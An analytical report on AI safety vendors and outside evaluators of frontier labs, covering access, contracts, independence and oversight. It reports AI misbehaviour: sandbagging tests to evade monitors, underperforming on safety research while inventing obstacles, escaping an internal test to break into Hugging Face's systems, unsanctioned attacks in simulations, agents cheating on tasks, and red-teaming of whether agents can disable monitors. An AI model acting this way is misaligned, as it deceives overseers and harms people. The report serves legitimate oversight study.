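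Withholding the chain of thought is probably the most effective way for a lab to limit a vendor, though labs have other reasons to do it. When OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model in 2024, it said it hid the reasoning because of user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring the reasoning. Rivals could train their own models on the full text. OpenAI also wanted to avoid training the model to make its reasoning look acceptable, which would make the reasoning less useful for monitoring. These are better reasons for hiding the text from the public than for hiding it from a vetted vendor that has agreed to keep it confidential.

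The reasoning text is becoming less informative even for OpenAI. According to its system card, Astra is better than its predecessor at controlling what it writes in its chain of thought and less likely to include incriminating information. When researchers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on tests without getting caught, though OpenAI found it better behaved overall. Semafor's *Astra kicks off AI monitoring debate* (2026) reported that Astra appeared to do less of its thinking in text at all. Even if a vendor got access to the reasoning, the best evidence might by then be in the activations, where the lab has an even larger advantage.

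A lab's terms of use can restrict how a vendor builds its product. OpenAI's 2023 business terms let customers use its models' output to train a classifier, but not to sell that classifier to others. Guardrail products are often classifiers. Rate limits can also affect vendors that depend on a lab's filter or model, and LiteLLM advises high-traffic customers in its documentation to watch them. A vendor can avoid both problems by using open-weight models.

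Early access favors the companies a lab selects. OpenAI first offered Astra's advanced cybersecurity abilities to a small group of testers and planned to widen access for defensive work later. A testing company outside that group would have had to write its attacks with a weaker model.

OpenAI also makes Astra refuse a wider range of cyber requests from accounts it considers higher-risk. If a vendor's test attacks put its account in that group, Astra might refuse more of them than it would from an ordinary customer, making the model look safer than it is. The vendor could reduce the problem by testing through its customers' accounts, but OpenAI might then consider those accounts higher-risk too.

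### Cursor and Windsurf

A lab can also stop supplying a company altogether. The best-known cases involve Cursor and Windsurf, which were coding tools rather than safety tools and competed with the labs' own coding products.

On August 28, 2026, OpenAI told SpaceX that it would stop supplying models to Cursor. Shah and Kalia reported for Reuters that SpaceX had just completed its $60 billion purchase of Anysphere, the start-up behind Cursor. The contract let OpenAI cancel within a limited time after a change of ownership. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) proposed ending access on November 12 and described this as the maximum notice under the contract. OpenAI also withheld future models, including Astra, during the 76-day notice period.

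OpenAI said it couldn't be confident that SpaceX would follow its terms of service. It said that Twitter had broken its contract with OpenAI after Musk bought the company, and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI, the maker of Grok and now part of SpaceX, had violated OpenAI's terms. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to act. IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) argues that the decision strengthened Codex and made access to models a competitive weapon. But OpenAI had worked with Cursor for nearly four years and continued to supply it after launching Codex, so competition from Cursor alone doesn't explain the timing.

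Anthropic had done something similar in June 2025, when it sharply reduced Windsurf's direct access to its Claude models at short notice after news reports that OpenAI was buying Windsurf. Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan said "it would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news*. Kaplan also mentioned a shortage of computing power. Windsurf's chief executive said the company had wanted to pay for the full capacity.

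Windsurf soon found other suppliers for the older Claude models but not for the new Claude 4, DeepLearning.AI reported in *Gemini 2.5 Pro June update now available in preview*. Cursor and other competing tools seemed to have had Claude 4 from its first day, according to The American Bazaar. OpenAI's planned purchase of Windsurf, which had led to the loss of access, then fell through. Google hired Windsurf's leaders and licensed its technology, and another coding company, Cognition, took over most of the rest, according to *Powers Realign in AI-Assisted Coding*.

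In at least some cases, users of both tools could still connect to the missing models with their own API keys. Some safety vendors could likewise rely on their customers' access. A guardrail that checks traffic between the retailer and OpenAI relies on the retailer's contract, so it would keep working if OpenAI cancelled the vendor's account. But if the vendor pays OpenAI for the model that judges difficult messages, it would have to find a replacement and repeat its testing. A testing company that needs early access to new models has no substitute for that access.

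A vendor should therefore read the change-of-ownership clause in its contract before it sells itself to a lab's rival. The law may offer little help. The Next Web's *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (2026) points out that European rules on switching cloud providers protect customers who leave a provider but not those the provider drops.

### Who would pay for an outside tool?

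*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of 30 AI agents, found no documented guardrails for nine of them. Consumer agents usually had some built in, while platforms for building agents generally left guardrails to their customers. Seven of the 13 business agents had options for setting up guardrails but no documented sandboxing. Some agents may have guardrails that aren't documented, but a company that builds its own agent on one of these platforms has a reason to look for outside help.

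Investors expect such companies to pay for it. AIR Security came out of stealth in September 2026 with $50 million for a firewall that checks the plugins and other add-ons agents use (Townsend, 2026, *AI Agent Firewall Startup AIR Security Emerges From Stealth With $50 Million*). Rein Security raised $25 million (Wheatley, 2026, *Rein Security raises $25M to rein in insecure AI agents*), and Pretxt launched a runtime oversight layer with $5 million in funding (Wheatley, 2026, *With $5M in funding, Pretxt launches runtime oversight layer*). Including Dante's $10 million and Vero Security's $11 million, these five start-ups raised about $101 million in under three months.

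This is evidence of what investors hope for, not of how much customers are paying. Start-ups at this stage rarely publish their revenue, and some investors may be counting on a sale to a larger security company. Resellers are already wary. In *The 10 Hottest AI Security Startups Of 2026 (So Far)* (Alspach, 2026), an executive at a large reseller describes trying to separate start-ups with lasting value from those that offer a narrow feature.

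Customers that use several labs' models are the most natural buyers of independent tools, since they can apply one set of rules everywhere. *Promptfoo Trust Risk Post Acquisition*, by the investment research firm Sacra, argues that a company using only OpenAI's models may be content with OpenAI's security tools, while one using several labs' models will often want a neutral tester. This is reasonable, but it is Sacra's opinion, not survey evidence. Frontier and the cloud filters also work across models, so a vendor has to offer more than compatibility.

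A vendor's neutrality is worth more to a buyer that has someone to assess it. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Vero Security raises $11M seed to police AI agents at work* that most big companies still add AI security to an existing employee's job. An employee with little time to compare products will be tempted to turn on whatever the lab provides. In corporate security, independent companies did best where customers had specialists, and AI vendors may have to wait for their customers to hire specialists too.

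An insurer could create stronger demand for neutral monitors. Because it would pay when the retailer's agent issued thousands of bad refunds, it might insist on a monitor that wasn't sold by the lab supplying the model. But it would care mainly about losses, and if customers who used the lab's monitor made no more claims than other customers, it would have little reason to ask them to buy another.

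### Which positions vendors can hold

Gateway vendors can probably keep their access but not their current prices. The retailer controls the traffic, so a lab can't easily shut the vendor out. But good content filters are free or nearly free, and Astra's resistance to prompt injection suggests that even specialized filters may be needed less. A gateway has a better chance if it also applies the retailer's own rules or makes it easy to switch models. Large customers might pay for that, while most small shops will probably use the built-in filter.

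Hooks look like the best place for a vendor to prevent harm. A hook can stop a refund before it happens and use business records that the lab doesn't have. This advantage depends on customers continuing to build agents with their own or open-source software. If most of them move to agents that run entirely on a lab's platform, the lab will decide which hooks exist, and vendors there will depend on it almost as much as the parental-control developers depended on Apple.

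Log readers are also in a fairly strong position, especially at companies with many agents from different suppliers. They can combine records that no single lab has, and they don't need special access from the labs if the customer keeps its own logs. They face strong competition from Frontier and from established monitoring companies such as Datadog, which already collect much of the same data. A successful independent tool may therefore come from an established company rather than a new start-up.

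Vendors whose tools read a model's chain of thought can't compete on closed models unless the lab shares that text. They can build a business on open-weight models, but their products won't cover a retailer's agent that runs on Astra or Claude. A lab that agreed to share the text could later withdraw access, and the text may keep getting less useful for monitoring.

Activation readers depend on the lab even more, because they need to run alongside the model. An outside company can do this work for a lab, as Goodfire might, or for customers that run open-weight models themselves. It can't sell the retailer an independent activation monitor for a closed model, so the retailer has to rely on the lab's monitor and on whoever the lab allows to test it.

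## Can the outside evaluators of frontier labs stay independent?

Labs let only a few outside organizations examine the models and internal systems that customers can't reach. No lab owns METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, three of the best known. But all three need a lab's permission to do their most important work, and during 2026 more of that work moved into the labs' offices.

### Who pays the evaluators?

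METR is a nonprofit that relies on donations, including about $17 million in 2024 through the Audacious Project, a group of philanthropists that TED brings together. It doesn't charge labs for its evaluations, though it has accepted free access to their models and free computing credits. The labs are often willing to pay. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the company offers every outside assessor compensation, either in money or in credits for using its models, and some decline.

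Transluce, also a nonprofit, publishes a policy on its independence and offers Docent, a tool for analyzing what AI agents have done. Apollo Research has worked for a wider range of clients. By 2024 it had a contract with the UK's AI Safety Institute to develop tests for deception, and had tested an OpenAI service before launch.

Apollo now also has a commercial monitoring product, Watcher. Income from Watcher could make Apollo less dependent on labs and donors, but it creates a conflict of interest. Apollo's current work at OpenAI includes judging whether the lab would notice a model planning to get around its controls. Harsh findings about OpenAI's monitoring might help Apollo sell Watcher, while lenient ones might keep OpenAI friendly to Apollo, which builds tools for use with OpenAI's models. There is no sign that either incentive has influenced Apollo's findings, but readers of those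 findings should know about both. OpenAI's standard contract limits part of the problem by letting evaluators use their results for research and education but not commercially.

An evaluator can also depend on a lab without taking its money. *Scheming research*, Apollo Research's page on AI that covertly pursues goals its developers didn't intend, lists Apollo's work on 16 model releases from August 2024 to July 2026. Twelve of the releases were OpenAI's, three were Anthropic's and one was Meta's. This partly reflects how often OpenAI releases models, but Apollo would still lose most of this work if OpenAI stopped inviting it. A limit on the share of fees from any one client wouldn't detect this dependence.

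### Testing finished models from outside

Most early evaluations took place shortly before a model's release. For OpenAI's o3 in 2025, METR, Apollo and the company Pattern Labs tested both early versions and the final candidates, according to OpenAI's answers in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025).

OpenAI's contracts gave it a great deal of control over what these evaluators published. Excerpts that OpenAI released in November 2025 show that evaluators needed its written approval before publishing anything. The contracts classified both an evaluator's findings about an unreleased model and the contract terms as confidential, so an evaluator might have needed OpenAI's permission even to disclose the approval requirement. OpenAI said it reviewed reports for confidentiality and accuracy, and it approved some unflattering ones, including one in which Apollo found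 that the o1 model was capable of basic scheming.

Even complete freedom to publish wouldn't have fixed the other limits of this approach. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) describes three. A model can do serious harm inside a lab long before its release. The danger also depends on the lab's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of the model. And models increasingly recognize when someone is testing them. In February 2026 Apollo declined to give a formal assessment of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic said Apollo had seen the model recognize tests so often that learning much would have required many more experiments.

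Evaluators began to assess whole companies instead of single models. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), four AI developers gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, and information about how the companies used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies then decided which non-public information METR could include in its public report.

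METR also carried out what Charnock and colleagues call the first embedded assessment, in which outsiders work with a lab's internal systems and staff. In March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its own agents. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes a similar exercise at OpenAI that summer, in which one person from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent three weeks testing whether agents could disable or avoid OpenAI's monitors. The two testers could read the company's code, the monitors' instructions and internal documents, and they interviewed about a dozen staff. They gave their 61-page report only to OpenAI, and METR published its own account in October.

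METR and Redwood also investigated an incident in which OpenAI's models escaped from an internal test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The investigators had six days in OpenAI's offices. According to Charnock and colleagues, the investigators couldn't question the model involved or examine the relevant infrastructure data directly, and they had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

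### The September pledges

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for AI companies to pace the development of frontier models. As a first step, he committed Anthropic to hosting embedded evaluators who would check whether it followed its stated safety practices. Sam Altman made a similar promise for OpenAI on September 12. *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training* (Constantin, 2026) reports that independent evaluators would get desks, badges and laptops, employee-level access, and the right to publish their findings. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support for the idea.

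"Employee-like access" is ambiguous because a lab's employees have different levels of access. Charnock and colleagues propose a useful definition, under which evaluators should get the same access as the lab's own staff who do similar risk assessments, or as its senior researchers on alignment, the work of making models behave as their developers intend. The lab should grant any other request from an evaluator unless it has a specific reason to refuse, which it should explain. Evaluators should also be there continuously and publish at least every three months.

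OpenAI had already become less specific by September 22. It said it would let outsiders assess models during training but named no partners, and it said only that it might bring evaluators into its offices for the most sensitive work.

OpenAI also published a set of principles on the same day, which Constantin (2026) describes in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. Assessors would examine OpenAI's safety cases, which are structured arguments that the company is managing the risks of something it plans to do. A safety case for training a model might claim that the training doesn't reward deception, and an assessor would check the evidence. OpenAI would get time to fix problems before assessors published their findings, and it could request redactions. A delay makes sense for a security flaw that attackers could exploit, but it is harder to justify for a finding that a training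 method rewards deception, because outsiders can't exploit that in the same way.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) welcomed the pledges but warned that they might achieve little if evaluators lacked enough access, resources or influence over the labs' decisions.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

News came out on October 1 that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff. Two of them, the researchers Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face incident. Korbak was also METR's technical contact at the company. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a program manager.

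OpenAI said all three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). In an October 9 statement, it cited an internal investigation and a "significant breach of trust" (EconoTimes, 2026, *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits*). OpenAI told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct by the three, but it didn't give specific reasons or connect the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident.

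In a joint letter published on October 8, the three former employees denied any wrongdoing in their communication with METR. They also denied leaking to The Information, which had published an article about concerns over OpenAI's ability to monitor its Astra model. Korbak said OpenAI had told him, in conversation but not in writing, that the reason for his departure was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said OpenAI had instead accused her of accessing an executive's email. She said the company had given her this access for recruiting and that its IT staff hadn't removed it when she asked.

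Outsiders can't tell from these accounts who is right. OpenAI is entitled to enforce its confidentiality rules, even when an employee is working with an evaluator. But an evaluator relies on employees to explain the records and mention what they leave out. If an employee is dismissed and says it was for talking to the evaluator, others will probably say less, whether or not the dismissal was justified. OpenAI could reduce that effect by publishing clear rules on what staff can tell evaluators.

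The letter expressed fear that OpenAI would use the dismissals to end its work with METR or to give outside auditors much less access. OpenAI kept working with METR and signed a new agreement with it in November. That month's agreements gave narrower access than Altman had promised, but there is no evidence that the dismissals were the reason.

### The four agreements with OpenAI

On November 16 OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The table lists their main terms, with a dash for any that are unconfirmed.

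| Term | Apollo | METR | Transluce | Goodfire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI, and whether it would notice | Misbehavior during one large training run | Quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Monitoring and debugging of training |
| Duration | Four months, with a team of six | — | Six weeks from early December | — |
| Systems seen | Selected public and unreleased models, training data, test results, monitoring systems | Versions of the model from that run, transcripts, monitoring records | A few models, including at least one internal-only model, with raw chains of thought; selected tests; many transcripts | Models' internal workings |
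| Payment by OpenAI | — | METR doesn't charge labs | None, but OpenAI covers computing costs | — |
| Approval of staff | — | — | OpenAI must approve each person | — |
| Contact with employees | Pre-approved employees; others only after Apollo involves OpenAI | — | Not among the published terms | OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |
| Redaction | Confidential information, but not findings that are merely unfavorable | Confidential information | Intellectual property and other non-public information | Confidential information |
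| Publication | Two reports | Findings, after redaction | One report, on released models only | Findings as the work progresses |
| Dispute route | — | — | OpenAI contact, then executives and a board committee | — |

Transluce has the clearest financial independence of the four. It takes no payment from OpenAI, and it has published detailed terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. But OpenAI controls Transluce's access, and their agreement includes an unusual restriction. Transluce will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish any results about such models.

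Suppose Transluce finds that OpenAI's test for deception catches 90% of a released model's lies but only 40% of an internal model's. The public report could include only the 90% figure. That figure would be true, but readers might conclude that the test works well on OpenAI's newest models, which may be the ones that matter most. Transluce can say publicly if OpenAI's restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions, so it could warn readers, though perhaps without explaining why. The Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, will receive the full report.

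Transluce can also take disputes about access or redactions to this committee, directly if necessary. This is a safeguard against an executive who only wants to avoid embarrassment. But the committee belongs to the same organization as the lab, and Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators eventually be able to take serious unresolved concerns to a government body.

Apollo's agreement covers more of OpenAI's work and leaves Apollo free to describe the agreement's limits. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) calls this right "meta-transparency" and treats it as essential to the deal. If OpenAI redacts the evidence for a conclusion, Apollo can explain how the redaction affects the conclusion and readers' ability to check it. This is a considerable improvement on the contract terms OpenAI published a year earlier, under which even the conditions of an evaluation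 were confidential.

Another rule limits what Apollo can publish from conversations, according to Apollo's summary of the terms, which Mowshowitz quotes. If an engineer told Apollo that a monitor was switched off for a week in October, Apollo couldn't publish this unless it found independent proof, perhaps in the logs, or OpenAI formally confirmed it. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the report. The rule protects OpenAI against gossip, and a careful evaluator would want to check the engineer's story anyway. But it could also let OpenAI keep quiet about a problem that left no record.

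METR's agreement gives it more control over the choice of questions. OpenAI plans to let METR examine its largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. METR would set its own priorities and decide what to search for. OpenAI chose the run, but using the largest one leaves it less room to pick one it knows went well. METR and OpenAI have also agreed in principle on another assessment of OpenAI's monitoring. METR doesn't depend on OpenAI's money, so its main weakness is that OpenAI can decide whether METR gets to examine another run.

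Goodfire's agreement is closer to technical consulting. Its researchers will use Goodfire's platform to examine what happens inside models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers find and fix problems in training, though Goodfire will publish some findings as the work progresses. Mowshowitz thinks it looks a lot like contract work. The work may be very useful to OpenAI, and it may even do more for safety than a public report would. But announcing it alongside METR's work doesn't make Goodfire an auditor. OpenAI explored buying Goodfire earlier in the year but doesn't own it, while Anthropic holds a stake in the company.

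### What AEF-1 would require

Transluce plans to describe its working conditions using AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's minimum standard. AEF-1 calls for adequate access, which depends on the question the evaluator is trying to answer. Transluce says its access isn't comparable to an employee's. That access may be enough to judge the particular alignment tests OpenAI shows it, but to judge whether OpenAI tests its models well in general, Transluce would also need to know what OpenAI left out. It can ask for more, and it will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

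AEF-1 also requires enough computing power, which OpenAI is providing to Transluce and Apollo. A small nonprofit couldn't otherwise afford to run large numbers of tests on a frontier model. But the tests run on OpenAI's equipment, so the evaluators might not be able to repeat them after they leave.

Evaluators also need enough time. Transluce will have a large number of transcripts to read in six weeks, starting in early December and including Christmas and New Year. Apollo has four months, which should let it investigate surprises instead of just reporting them. Both periods are short compared with the continuous presence that Charnock and colleagues recommend, and a lab can change its practices after the evaluators leave.

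The standard gives evaluators control over the scope of their work, and Apollo seems to have had much of that control. On October 1, Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) set out four claims a developer should be able to make: that training didn't encourage the model to subvert its controls, that strong tests found no tendency to do so, that the model never tried to during internal use, and that the lab would detect any reasoning about doing so. OpenAI's agreement with Apollo, announced six weeks later, covers almost exactly these claims. Goodfire's work, by contrast, follows OpenAI's engineering needs.

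AEF-1's clause on methods is easier to meet, since METR can design its own searches and experiments and Transluce can use some of its own tools and tests. The clause on presentation is harder to meet. Transluce has editorial control over its report but can't include results about internal-only models. The Forum's separate letter on embedded evaluators asks for full editorial control, which seems hard to reconcile with a ban on a whole category of results.

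AEF-1's rule on shareholdings doesn't cover job offers, but OpenAI's protocols include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. Charnock and colleagues suggest cooling-off periods mainly to protect a lab's secrets. Barring evaluators from taking a job at a lab soon after assessing it would also protect their independence.

METR and Transluce can stay financially independent by continuing to turn down the labs' money, but OpenAI still decides what they see and whether they come back. Transluce hopes to return in early 2027 for a broader assessment, so it will write its first report while negotiating the terms of its next visit. It could reduce any pressure to soften the report by settling those terms before OpenAI sees it.

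### Critics and evaluators on the terms

Many safety researchers thought the program fell far short of what Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, criticized its narrow scope in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). She said only two of the four assessors really seemed able to talk to employees. If an employee who isn't on Apollo's approved list contacts its team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

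This rule could matter most when an employee is worried about the company. An employee can't tell Apollo about a disabled monitor without OpenAI finding out, and the recent dismissals would make many people hesitate. Von Arx also objected that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Formal documents show what a team decided, while messages often show who disagreed, what went wrong and how seriously people took it.

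Full access to Slack would also expose salaries, personal problems and business plans that have nothing to do with safety. OpenAI could avoid most of this by giving evaluators only the channels where staff discuss training, monitoring and incidents. Evaluators still wouldn't see private messages, but this would be much better than having no access.

OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the list and that it has a process for confirming what they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with outside assessors, said the company was giving deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. The agreements do give outsiders training data, raw chains of thought and unreleased models, which few had seen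 before. But that access doesn't answer the complaint that Altman had promised employee-level access only two months earlier.

Korbak, who had by then left the company, called the promise an overstatement that OpenAI wanted to withdraw quietly. Mowshowitz noticed that OpenAI presented the program as meeting its commitments under an accord with the White House and didn't mention Altman's pledge. He was still glad about the program, since nobody had forced OpenAI to run it, and hoped the pilot would lead to something better.

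The evaluators seem to have accepted for much the same reason. Transluce describes its work as a first step that gives it information outsiders generally haven't been able to see. Apollo argued in September that evaluators needed access equivalent to an employee's, but then agreed to less. If it had refused, it might have been left testing finished models from outside, which it already believed couldn't have caught the Hugging Face incident. By accepting, it gets better evidence and can tell the public what is missing.

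This is risky because OpenAI can tell customers and politicians that four respected organizations are assessing it, and few people will read the sections on limitations. If the evaluators never refuse an agreement, OpenAI has little reason to improve the terms. They have some bargaining power because labs have only a few credible evaluators to choose from. Apollo withheld an assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because the evidence was too weak, and it could do the same if OpenAI refused the access it needed to reach a conclusion.

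### Anthropic and Accenture

Anthropic was ahead of OpenAI in letting outsiders examine its internal systems. In November, METR was still publishing about the company, with a report on how much Anthropic was using AI to speed up the development of new models. The report prompted concern about AI systems that improve themselves, according to NPR. Anthropic has thus let an evaluator publish findings that are awkward for it in at least one case.

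For its permanent program, however, Anthropic chose a much larger and less independent partner, the consulting company Accenture. In September it announced that it would embed Accenture evaluators and pay the company at least $1 billion over five years, Constantin reported. Faculty, a London AI company that Accenture bought in 2026, leads the evaluation work.

A billion dollars could pay for more evaluation than any nonprofit has been able to offer. If all of it goes to evaluation, it comes to at least $200 million a year, about twelve times METR's entire $17 million grant from the Audacious Project. Accenture could hire hundreds of specialists and keep them at Anthropic all year, instead of sending one or two people for three weeks. As a large public company that routinely handles clients' secrets, it may also find it easier to satisfy Anthropic's security staff.

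Accenture as a whole wouldn't depend on the money either. Its annual revenue is about $70 billion, so $200 million would be roughly 0.3%, far below the 10% or 15% limits that other professions set on revenue from a single client. But the people who evaluate Anthropic would work in a unit that might get most of its income from Anthropic, and a manager whose team would shrink without the contract has a reason to keep the client happy.

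Accenture's other dealings with Anthropic may be a bigger problem than the fee. Accenture has the largest deployment of any customer of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. In December 2025 the two companies announced a joint business group and plans to train about 30,000 Accenture employees to use Claude. If Accenture's evaluators found a serious flaw in Claude, the finding could hurt sales elsewhere in the company and disrupt the work of thousands of colleagues.

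Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture doesn't appear to meet the AI Evaluator Forum's conditions for embedded evaluators, which rule out other significant business with the lab. It also seems to conflict with Anthropic's own view that an evaluator shouldn't depend financially or operationally on the company it evaluates. Constantin reported that when Anthropic announced the contract, it acknowledged that a shared fund or a government ought to pay evaluators, and said it was paying Accenture itself because no such funding existed yet.

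Combining these roles has caused problems in accounting. In 2000 the firm Arthur Andersen earned $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million for other work there, and some of its auditors had permanent offices in Enron's building. Andersen kept approving accounts that hid large debts until Enron collapsed the next year. Working so closely with Enron gave the auditors plenty of information but made them less willing to challenge the company. Even if they take no money, embedded AI evaluators could face the same pressure after months of sharing an office with people they like and might want to work for.

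OpenAI's agreements and Anthropic's contract have nearly opposite weaknesses. Transluce has no financial reason to please OpenAI, but it has six weeks and a limited selection of material. Accenture may have years and a large staff, but it has several reasons to please Anthropic. Anthropic could make Accenture's work more credible without waiting for new funding. It could let METR or Transluce choose a sample of Accenture's assessments, repeat them with the same access, and publish any differences. Accenture's evaluators would then know that someone who doesn't sell Claude might check their conclusions.

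## What does oversight lose if the labs own the tools?

Suppose OpenAI let its agreements with outside evaluators lapse, Anthropic kept only Accenture, and the labs bought every popular testing tool. The labs would still test their models, probably with more people and computing power than any outsider has. But five things could get worse:

- A lab could keep bad results to itself.
- Its tests and monitors could have the same blind spots as its models.
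- Outsiders couldn't compare the labs on one scale.
- Regulators would have to rely on data from the companies they regulate.
- Fewer people outside the labs would know enough to question them.

The evidence is much stronger for some of these losses than for others.

### Bad results that stay private

A company's researchers can find and document a serious problem and still have no say in whether the public hears about it. At Facebook, for example, internal research found that many teenage girls who already felt bad about their bodies said Instagram made it worse. The public learned of this in 2021 because a former employee, Frances Haugen, had copied the documents.

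A lab can also give people the wrong impression by choosing the more reassuring of two accurate descriptions. In August 2026 Anthropic wrote in a public risk report that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version of the report, which Anthropic let METR read. In that version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

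METR also made its own estimate in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small team spent 11 weeks studying test scores, computing power, staffing data and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

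The estimate is very uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyzes the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if METR includes other labs' models (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). But outsiders could hardly have made it without Anthropic's data. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) explains that someone who looked only at released models could argue that progress had jumped once and then continued at its old rate. Scores for unreleased models made that much harder to believe.

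METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. The public would be unlikely to hear about such a disagreement if Anthropic's own staff had done the review.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so readers can't check the main conclusion. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged the problem but argued that the details could show other labs how to go faster. This is a better justification than most, since faster AI development is what worries many people about the finding. METR could at least tell readers that important evidence was missing and which conclusions depended on it, whereas an in-house team would have needed Anthropic's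 permission to do so.

Anthropic has tolerated criticism in other cases. METR concluded in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's February report hadn't adequately supported its claim that the risk was very low. In October, Anthropic had the right to veto a METR review of its claims about misaligned models but didn't redact anything, according to *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). These cases are encouraging, but they don't show how many findings labs have held back, because outsiders don't hear about those.

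### Shared blind spots

If a lab's monitor misses 10% of harmful actions, adding a second monitor that also misses 10% could reduce the share missed by both to 1%, provided the two fail for unrelated reasons. If both miss the same actions, the second adds nothing. Two monitors from one lab may share an underlying model, training examples and assumptions about what counts as dangerous.

A recent failure at OpenAI fits this pattern. The company's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra did worse work on some safety research without saying so. Staff had seen the model abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. On matched coding tasks, it completed about 10% of the graded items when researchers presented the work as safety research and about 16% when they presented it as capabilities research. OpenAI's monitors mostly missed this, but an outside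 monitor might have too, because mediocre work is hard to distinguish from sabotage.

Outsiders may help more by asking different questions than by using different software. OpenAI judged Astra better behaved overall than its predecessor. Before the release, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested whether Astra would attack targets outside the limits of a cybersecurity exercise. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reported that it did so more often than two earlier OpenAI models, in simulations where the researchers had switched off the filters that would normally block such attacks. Both judgments could be right, but a reader who had only OpenAI's would not have known that Astra did worse on this specific behavior. METR's October 2026 review of OpenAI's internal monitoring also found gaps in a system that the company's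 own staff had built.

Labs also use their models to help check their own conclusions. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes Claude's review of the company's misalignment assessment. Such a review may well catch mistakes that people miss, but if Claude had a hidden flaw, the same flaw could affect the review.

Outside tools may also share the labs' blind spots, since many evaluators use the labs' models to read transcripts and score answers. The Mistral result in the BELLS-O tests even suggests that a filter can be better at catching text from a related model. So the evidence for this loss is weaker than the evidence for the loss from unpublished results.

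### No common scale

Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Anthropic uses its own version of the index, and OpenAI reports one too (Mowshowitz, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). Labs have a good reason to do this, since they can include models and tests that outsiders don't have. But the more each version depends on private data, the harder it is to tell whether one lab is ahead of another.

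Comparing models matters for safety as well as capability. Gray Swan, a company that tests and secures AI systems, runs the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which covers 17 benchmarks and has reports on 78 models. The company keeps the test questions private so that they don't end up in training data, and publishes every result. One benchmark measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. For example, an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage deleted a large file that another team was still using.

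In *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, Faisal (2026) found that the seven models that cheated least all came from OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and its Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. If Google had tested only its own models, it could have truthfully reported that Neon cheated far less than Flash, and customers wouldn't have known that some rivals' models cheated even less.

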